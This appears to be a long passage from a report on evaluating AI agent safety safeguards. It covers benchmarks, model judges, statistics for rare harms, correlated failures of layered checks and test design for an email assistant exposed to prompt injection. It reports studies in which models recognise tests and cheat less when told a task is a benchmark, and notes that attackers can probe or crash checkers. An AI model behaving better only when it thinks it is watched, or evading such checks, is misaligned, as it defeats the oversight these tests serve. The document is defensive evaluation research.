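| Harmful actions | Emails in a year that give a known recipient false or confidential information | 12 | 12 |
| Harm | Money lost in a year | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The 400 unconfirmed emails were harmless replies to new customers. So far the filter has made nobody safer, but it may still be worth having because a real attacker could turn up next year.

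A model can also score well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the second-worst on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injection. Both results can be right because the benchmarks test different behaviour, but a developer who chose a model by one of these scores could pick one of the worst on the other.

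*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). This finding depends heavily on the paper's AgentDojo result that every prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That result is doubtful because neither model obeyed any of 50 injections from InjecAgent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5 in an adapted version of AgentDojo.

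The AgentDojo ranking may be reversed, because the researchers calculated attack success as one minus a "security" score that may already have counted successful attacks. If so, Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two of the other benchmarks, would also be the least safe on AgentDojo instead of the safest. A reversed ranking would be just as consistent across groups of tasks, so the consistency the researchers found across most groups doesn't support their conclusion that the vulnerability is genuine.

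### Cases that a test leaves out

An agent can pass every case in a benchmark and still fail in situations that nobody thought to include. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited three benchmarks for such gaps.

1. A language model listed sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly set off, and worked out how each could go wrong. An agent might pick the wrong search result, for example, or never check whether a payment went through.
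2. The model turned these sequences into 500 test cases for each setting, such as email or banking, with different kinds of users and instructions.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a model wrote a rule that would prevent the failure. The researchers reduced these to a short list that was enough to make the agent pass the whole benchmark.
4. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and reran the new cases. Those in which the agent still acted unsafely counted as uncovered.

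In one uncovered case, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. The table shows the range of uncovered cases across four settings for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

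Chen and colleagues summarise this by saying that the benchmarks fail to expose more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. But for GPT-5, only 7% to 13% of cases were uncovered in five Agent-SafetyBench settings. A benchmark's contents don't change with the model, so the uncovered rate must also reflect how well a model follows the rules and applies them to new situations, which makes it a poor estimate of how much a benchmark leaves out. The cases themselves are more useful, because a builder can add them to the next test.

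The audit also suggests that it is better to write cases by starting from sequences of tool calls. With GPT-4o-mini as the email agent, 56% of the cases written this way were uncovered, compared with 32% when a model invented unsafe situations. But no list will be complete, so Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which risks they cover and which they leave out. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed did so.

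Safeguards that pass a fixed list of cases often do much worse in adaptive tests, where the attacker knows the safeguard and adjusts to it. In the same review, 89% of the benchmarks used fixed data.

### Mistakes by model judges

Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so researchers often have a language model judge whether the agent acted safely. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time about whether a response broke a given rule, almost as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%). However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

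Using several model judges doesn't necessarily reduce bias, because they can share the same one. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 answers. The difference was smaller when compared with the most lenient clinician, so some of the disagreement was among the clinicians.

Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a large improvement when harmful actions are rare. Let *p* be the true share of harmful runs, *s* the share of harmful runs the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is

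*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 1% of runs are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 5.85% of all runs. If a safeguard halves the harmful runs to 0.5%, the judge flags 5.43%, a relative drop of only 7%.

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*, though. If *f* is really 5% but the researchers believe it is 5.5%, they will estimate that 0.4% of runs were harmful before the safeguard, instead of 1%. They therefore need people to check a large random sample of runs, including runs the judge passed. The sample should cover both designs, since a safeguard may change how an agent writes and therefore how often the judge makes mistakes. The checkers should not know which design produced each run.

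Where possible, checking what happened is better than having a judge interpret a transcript. For example, software can record whether an invoice left the company. This works less well for harms such as misleading advice.

### Agents that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent treats it differently from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model distinguished the two kinds best.

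These figures show what models can do when asked directly. It is less clear how often they notice a test unprompted, or how they respond when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

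Agents may behave better when they think someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

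*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the other direction. It examined how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose had the opposite effect to a true one. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

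A comparison between an agent and its safeguarded version can still be fair if recognising the test affects both equally. But the safeguard can itself make the test easier to recognise, perhaps because its warnings look like part of an exercise. And if both versions behave perfectly because they recognise the test, the results can't show which is safer in real use.

Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested affects the results by running both versions of the agent with and without a sentence about being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is beside its results. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's attempt to make tests more realistic by using real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* extends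 the method to agents that use tools. The method can't reproduce situations that have not yet come up in real use, so it complements tests of rare dangers.

### Refusal and failure

An agent can score well on safety by refusing every task or by being too incompetent to finish a harmful one. AgentHarm, for instance, scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang and colleagues point out. This may partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's high score.

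Task success therefore belongs beside every safety result. Li, Fung and colleagues found that 24 of 40 agent safety benchmarks measured safety alone.

Suppose an agent given 1,000 tasks completes 900 and takes nine harmful actions. With a safeguard, it completes 300 and takes three. Harmful actions have fallen by two thirds, but making the agent refuse two thirds of its tasks at random could have achieved the same. A safeguard should do better than random refusal. The tool filter tested in *ActGuard* barely did, because it cut completed tasks almost as much as successful attacks.

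Some researchers combine safety and success in one number. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a benchmark for web agents that counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a policy. On average, agents' scores were less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rates. An agent can't score well on this measure by refusing everything, but a harmless failure and a dangerous success count the same, so separate figures for safety and success are still necessary.

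Tests of monitors, which flag unsafe behaviour by agents, have a similar problem. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct, so its F1 score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that a monitor that always raises the alarm scores higher than five of 21 real models, even though all 21 could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Such a monitor would stop all work. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records cleared, is only 0.5, the same as guessing.

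### Harms too rare to appear in a test

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 runs without a failure, a researcher can rule out only failure rates above 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 of them.

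| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. In the 12-model comparison by Li, Fung and colleagues, ten models obeyed none of the 50 injections from InjecAgent. The published confidence intervals still reach 7%, slightly more than 3/50, because the paper uses a different formula.

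Repeating a test case adds less information than running a new one. Anthropic's test of its automatic check used 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If an agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, the test would effectively have only 72 runs, and the bound would be about 4%.

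Researchers can learn more from each test run by focusing on dangerous situations. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, so an agent doing a million tasks a day faces about 100 attacks. If the agent gets through 300 test attacks without a failure, researchers can estimate that at most about one real attack a day will succeed. This estimate assumes that they know how common attacks are and that the test attacks are as good as real ones. Attacks may also become more frequent once attackers find a weakness.

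Yu and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate a cost in money. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed in 0.6% of cases that tried to make it infringe copyright. For a service with 3.6 million queries a year, of which they assume 1% are such attempts, that makes about 216 failures. If 0.2% of these lead to a legal claim, at an average of $31,591 each, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. Every input except the failure rate comes from outside the benchmark, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The researchers present the estimate only as a rough illustration, but it shows what else someone must know to infer harm from a score.

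The seriousness of each failure matters too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguished between more and less severe harm. On the others, an unnecessary notification could count as much as a large payment to the wrong account.

### Incident records

Records of failures in real use reflect harm more directly than any benchmark, and they can reveal dangers that testers missed. For example, when a long task fills an agent's working memory, software may summarise the earlier text and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, but they found no benchmark for this failure.

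Incidents can also show whether a benchmark has construct validity. If agents with better scores cause fewer serious incidents in similar work, the score probably measures something useful. The same review found that nobody had validated agent safety benchmarks this way.

The records undercount harm, however. Victims may not notice the harm or know that an agent was involved, and companies have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private. Investigators may also look in the wrong place. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a benchmark of agent teams in which audits of only the teams' output missed 41.7% of privacy violations.

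Undercounting distorts comparisons more when the share of incidents detected changes, and safeguards often change it. Suppose an agent causes 200 incidents a year and the company detects 20% of them, so it records 40. A new safeguard halves the incidents to 100, and its better logs raise the detection rate to 50%. The company now records 50 incidents, so the agent appears more dangerous than before.

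Companies can reduce this problem by recording how many tasks the agent handled and having people inspect a random sample of sessions, including sessions nobody complained about. If only ten tasks in a million go wrong, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so inspectors should also sample a larger share of the sessions that involve payments, deletions or confidential files.

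## Whether several safeguards add up

Catalogues advise builders to combine patterns so that an attack would have to get past all of them. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that although everyone recommends layers, nobody says how much a layer helps.

### The arithmetic of layers

The usual argument for layers runs as follows:

1. Each safeguard misses some share of attacks.
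2. Whether one safeguard misses an attack has no bearing on whether another does.
3. An attack succeeds only if every safeguard misses it.
4. Therefore, the share of attacks that succeed is the product of the individual shares.

If safeguards fail independently, two that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which, under the same assumption, the chance that all the safety techniques fail is one in ten billion.

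The premise that usually fails is independence. Let *p* be the share of attacks that each of two safeguards misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same attacks. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the two safeguards were independent, both would miss a share *p*². Overlap can add at most *p*(1 − *p*), the difference between *p* and *p*², and *ρ* sets how much of that is added. For *p* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

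In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the general formula for safeguards with different miss rates. They stress that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, adding a second layer still lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%.

Two safeguards can have correlated misses even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to spot and each safeguard misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each misses 55%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, together they miss

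0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%

This is more than three times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would suggest.

False alarms also accumulate, because any one layer can block a harmless action. If two layers each block 5% of harmless actions independently, together they block 9.75%. Correlation helps here, and if the layers' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the total falls to about 7.4%.

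### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same question in N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Prechelt and colleagues cite it as a case where engineers' intuition was wrong, sometimes spectacularly.

The classic test comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

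Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers made the same subtle mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

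Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's programming had been casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small. They also argued that their own experiment had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

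The critics may be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but they had not tested this. The experiment also did not show that N-version programming is useless. According to the reply, a single program failed in about 700 of a million cases on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed in about 40. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed in only about one case in a million.

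Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had used the wrong kind of circle in the same geometric calculation. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Over half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which two better ones can outvote, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

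Unusual inputs may make the overlap worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the failures of programs written by language models overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. This is a bad sign for safeguards, which matter most in unusual situations.

Nobody can establish by testing that very rare failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, and a builder multiplies these rates to get a joint miss rate of one in a million. To confirm that figure directly, testers would need to run about three million attacks without a joint miss.

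### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safeguards use one language model to check another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

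Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Their errors were only weakly correlated with those of smaller open models. Adding five such models to a panel of six leading ones made the votes more independent and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so making votes more independent doesn't guarantee the most accurate panel.

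Larger panels don't solve the problem. In Kohli's (2026) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since human annotators also disagreed about many of them. But the panel was also equivalent to about two independent judges on a different kind of task.

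Suppose an agent and its checker are each wrong about 10% of decisions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are then wrong about 5.5% of decisions, so the checker approves 55% of the agent's mistakes. If their errors were independent, it would approve only 10%. A builder who knows only that the checker is 90% accurate would greatly overestimate how many mistakes it catches.

A check that works differently may do better. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 agent actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database. One check used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

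| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Combining rules with a judge looks much better, but Yang doesn't claim to have proved that the two are independent. The rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test cases, and the rules missed 53% on a set of mostly cloud-related actions that they didn't target. On another team's collection, the rules and the judges missed many of the same cases, though the overlap was smaller than between two judges.

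In these tests, no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows both checks can look for an action that gets past both, and such an action may exist even if the two rarely miss the same ordinary attack.

A check can also use different information. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a model panel's approval against outside evidence when the models are likely to share a mistake. An email assistant, for example, could use ordinary software to compare the recipient's address with the company's client database instead of asking another model whether the email looks right.

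### Safeguards that change one another

The formula for joint misses assumes that each safeguard works as well in combination as it does alone. But adding a safeguard can lead people to check less. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, so 40% get through. The company then adds a filter that stops half of all harmful actions, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's. If the reviewer stays equally careful, 20% get through. If the reviewer trusts the filter and catches only 20% of the harmful actions that pass it, 40% get through (0.5 × 0.8), the same as before.

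Advocates of N-version programming deliberately made a similar trade. Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis's suggestion that combining unverified versions of a program might cut costs while increasing reliability. The diffusion of responsibility in agent teams suggests that agents can also become less careful.

Some layers work only if another is present. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. If a reviewer stops all of these, the judge misses 1.4% of dangerous actions. If nobody reviews them and they go ahead, it misses 9.8%.

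One safeguard can also disable another. For example, a filter might rewrite a web page to remove suspicious instructions and accidentally drop the label that marks the text as untrusted. A later check that relies on the label would then treat the text as safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against harmful requests and found that the assembled system refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted by combining the results of separate tests. An earlier safeguard can change the input to a later one, so separate tests can't reliably predict how the whole system will behave.

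Every layer adds parts that can fail. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding components. A model that checks an agent's actions may also read an attacker's text, and if it has tools, the attacker gains a second target. Developers must also decide what happens when the checking model crashes. If actions then go through unchecked, an attacker may try to crash it.

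### Trying every combination

A factorial test tries each combination of safeguards. With two, there are four versions of the agent: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose researchers run the same 1,000 attacks against each version of an email assistant, with these invented results:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 400 |
| Filter | 100 |
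| User approval | 200 |
| Filter and user approval | 95 |

The full table shows that approval adds almost nothing once the filter is in place. A test that compared using both safeguards with using neither would not reveal this, because it would show only the large combined fall from 400 to 95.

The filter alone lets through a quarter of the 400 attacks, and approval alone lets through half. If their misses were independent, the two together would let through

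400 × ¼ × ½ = 50

Because the attacks are the same in every version, the researchers can count how many succeeded against the filter alone and also against approval alone. If 70 did, shared misses explain the increase from 50 to 70. The remaining 25 successes suggest that the safeguards behave differently when combined. But agents vary from run to run, so the researchers would need to repeat each attack to rule out chance.

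The assistant's logs can help find the cause. If users approve the same dangerous emails more often when they know there is a filter, they are checking less. If the filter removes suspicious text that the approval request would otherwise have shown, it is weakening the approval step.

Now suppose 120 attacks had succeeded with both safeguards, more than with the filter alone. Users' carelessness couldn't have caused the increase, because every attack would still have to pass the filter. Adding approval must have weakened the filter or introduced a new fault. For instance, the software might skip the filter for any message a user has approved.

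Srinivasan and colleagues tested a safety document and a safety lead in this way. On the sepsis task, the document alone raised the average safety score by 15 points and the lead alone raised it by 26. Together they raised it by 32, less than the sum of 41. Adding the lead to the document still raised the score by 17 points, but adding the document to the lead raised it by only six.

Each added safeguard doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of five takes 32 versions of the system. Researchers can save work by starting with all five and removing one at a time, which takes only six versions. But if two safeguards stop the same attacks, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both will look useless, and a builder who then removes both will lose the protection.

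Yang took another shortcut and measured what a new layer adds to an existing set. For each group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three had missed and checked how many of those a further layer would catch. Summed over the four possible groups, the fixed rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, still caught nine. Extra rules for cloud services cut the fixed rules' own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing the three judges had missed.

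## How to test a claimed safeguard

A safeguard can be tested only if the claim made for it could turn out to be false. According to the plan-then-execute entry, hidden instructions cannot make the agent run a tool outside its plan. A reviewer can settle that by reading the code. A builder also wants to know whether an assistant with a locked plan does less harm than the one they would otherwise have built, and can find out only by comparing the two.

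### From a catalogue entry to a testable claim

For the email assistant, a testable claim might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which agents? | An email and calendar assistant running on one exact model version |
| Which tasks? | Office requests for which the assistant must read a message containing an attacker's instruction, and ordinary requests with no attack |
| Which harm? | Sending anyone false or confidential information |
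| Compared with what? | The same assistant with a plain warning in its instructions |
| How much better? | Harmful actions in 5% of runs with an attack, down from 10% |
| At what cost? | At most five percentage points fewer ordinary tasks completed |

This definition of harm includes a falsified email to the boss, which a locked plan does not prevent. If the researchers counted only unplanned tool calls, the test would be certain to favor the pattern.

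They also have to decide whether the claim covers only their test scenarios or similar ones too. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain, and two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. Builders need the second estimate because their users' mail will not match the test scenarios.

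### A comparator that took equal effort

A builder can write a warning in a few minutes, such as one telling the assistant not to follow instructions from strangers that appear in its messages. If the warning works as well as a locked plan, the builder can keep a more flexible assistant.

A safeguard may work no better than a simple reminder. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes an earlier study of employees who clicked on a fake phishing email. Those who then received training later did no better than those who only received emails warning of the consequences of failing again.

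The comparison is unfair if the team spends three weeks tuning the planning instructions and five minutes on the warning. Both versions should get the same number of drafts, tried out on scenarios that the final test doesn't use. The model, tools, mailbox and time limit should also be the same. The tests for *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, ran every version in the same surrounding software and changed only which layers of the defence were switched on.

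Any extra text may change how a model behaves. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a control reminder that is about as long as the real one but only asks for a clear and properly formatted answer. A similar control would show whether the content of the security warning matters. The researchers should also run some attacks against an assistant with no protection, to confirm that the attacks can succeed.

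### Checking that the plan is really locked

A product can be described as using plan-then-execute even if its agent ignores the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* used a program to compare agents' declared steps with their actions. Agents that saw their plan but were free to depart from it kept to its structure in 12% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on a fourth. They kept to long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but 6% of those with more than ten steps.

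That program allowed extra actions between the planned steps, but a security check can't allow them because one might forward an invoice. For the email assistant, the researchers must confirm from the logs that the model wrote the plan before it read any outside text, and that the software then ran the planned calls and no others. They should also attempt an unplanned call and confirm that the software rejects it.

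The plans also have to be good enough. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that the agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. If the locked version completes few tasks, someone should check whether its plans could have worked.

Suppose the software fails to lock the plan in 8% of runs. The main result should include every run under the version the researchers assigned, including these failures, because users would get software that sometimes fails. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Gringras (2026) used it in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of 60,112 scored answers that compared six models answering directly with the same models in three agent designs.

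### Running and grading the comparison

Researchers can assign each scenario to one version at random or run both versions on every scenario. Running both is usually better for software agents, if each run starts with a fresh copy of the mailbox. Researchers should alternate between the two versions so that a change in the model provider's service affects both.

Such changes happen. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. Matching the runs can also go wrong. An early analysis for *PACE* simply took the first forty rows of each results file. The researchers withdrew it and matched the runs by agent, attack and user request.

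Graders should not know which version produced a run. A transcript that opens with a locked plan reveals the version, so graders should see only the emails the assistant sent and the facts needed to judge them. Gringras removed traces of the agent design before a model judged any answers. Most answers were multiple-choice, so a program could compare them with the key instead.

The scoring method can determine the result. In Gringras's study, searching for keywords to identify refusals, instead of using a model judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out the variation in scores that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its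 instructions. Researchers can measure this variation by regrading some runs with another judge and different wording.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try many prompts and report the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices. Depending on the combination, the number had a strong effect, no effect, or a strong effect in the opposite direction.

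The remedy is to preregister the study, which means publishing its plan in advance, as Schulte and colleagues did for code coverage. Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rules for excluding runs and the number of prompts the researchers tried beforehand. For the email assistant, the preregistration should specify how to score a run in which the model fails to produce a valid plan. A sensible rule is to count the run as harmless but the task as incomplete.

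Researchers may still have to change a test after registering it. Gringras found that questions registered to test sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, did not measure it. Gringras registered a replacement, kept the original questions as a control and published a log of the changes, so readers can judge whether they favoured a particular result.

The plan can include two checks on the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses these checks for a different purpose. Comparing the warned assistant with an identical copy should show no difference. Comparing it with a version that has a known advantage, such as one that cannot send email, should show a large difference in harm.

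### How many runs the test needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of runs with a harmful action under the warning and *p*₂ the share with the locked plan. If all runs are independent, the number needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 5%,

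*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Smaller effects take far more runs. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% takes about 2,000 per version.

A single pass through a benchmark can easily mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores still varied when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports calculations showing that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes and a one-point improvement about 36.

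Variants of one scenario, perhaps with different names or a reworded attack, are not independent. With *m* variants whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of runs has to be multiplied by the same factor that discounts agreement among experts with correlated errors:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each version needs about 1,600 runs, or 160 scenarios with ten variants each. The researchers would learn as much from 430 different scenarios with one run each. A single scenario never provides more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent runs, however many variants it has. Variants are still useful if realistic scenarios take a lot of work to write and runs take little.

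The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but a small pilot can replace it with an estimate using the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Treating related questions as independent can seriously understate the uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading test was three times as large after accounting for questions about the same passage. Making up for a standard error three times as large takes about nine times as many questions.

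Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because some scenarios are hard for any assistant. Suppose 1,000 scenarios give these results:

| | Locked plan: harm | Locked plan: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: harm | 38 | 62 |
| Warning: no harm | 12 | 888 |

The warned assistant does harm in 100 scenarios and the locked one in 50. Only the scenarios where their results differ show which is safer. In 62 of these, only the warned assistant does harm, and in the other 12, only the locked one does. Both versions get the same scenarios, so neither can get more of the hard ones by chance, as could happen in an unpaired test. The two versions' results have a correlation of about 0.5, so the test needs only about 230 scenarios, each run once with each version.

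| Design | Scenarios | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios for each version, one run each | 430 per version | 430 |
| Different scenarios for each version, ten variants each | 160 per version | 1,600 |
| Same scenarios for both versions, one run each | 230 in total | 230 |

Miller recommends paired comparisons where practical, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing helps less if a locked plan and a warning fail in different scenarios, and it doesn't help at all if their results are uncorrelated.

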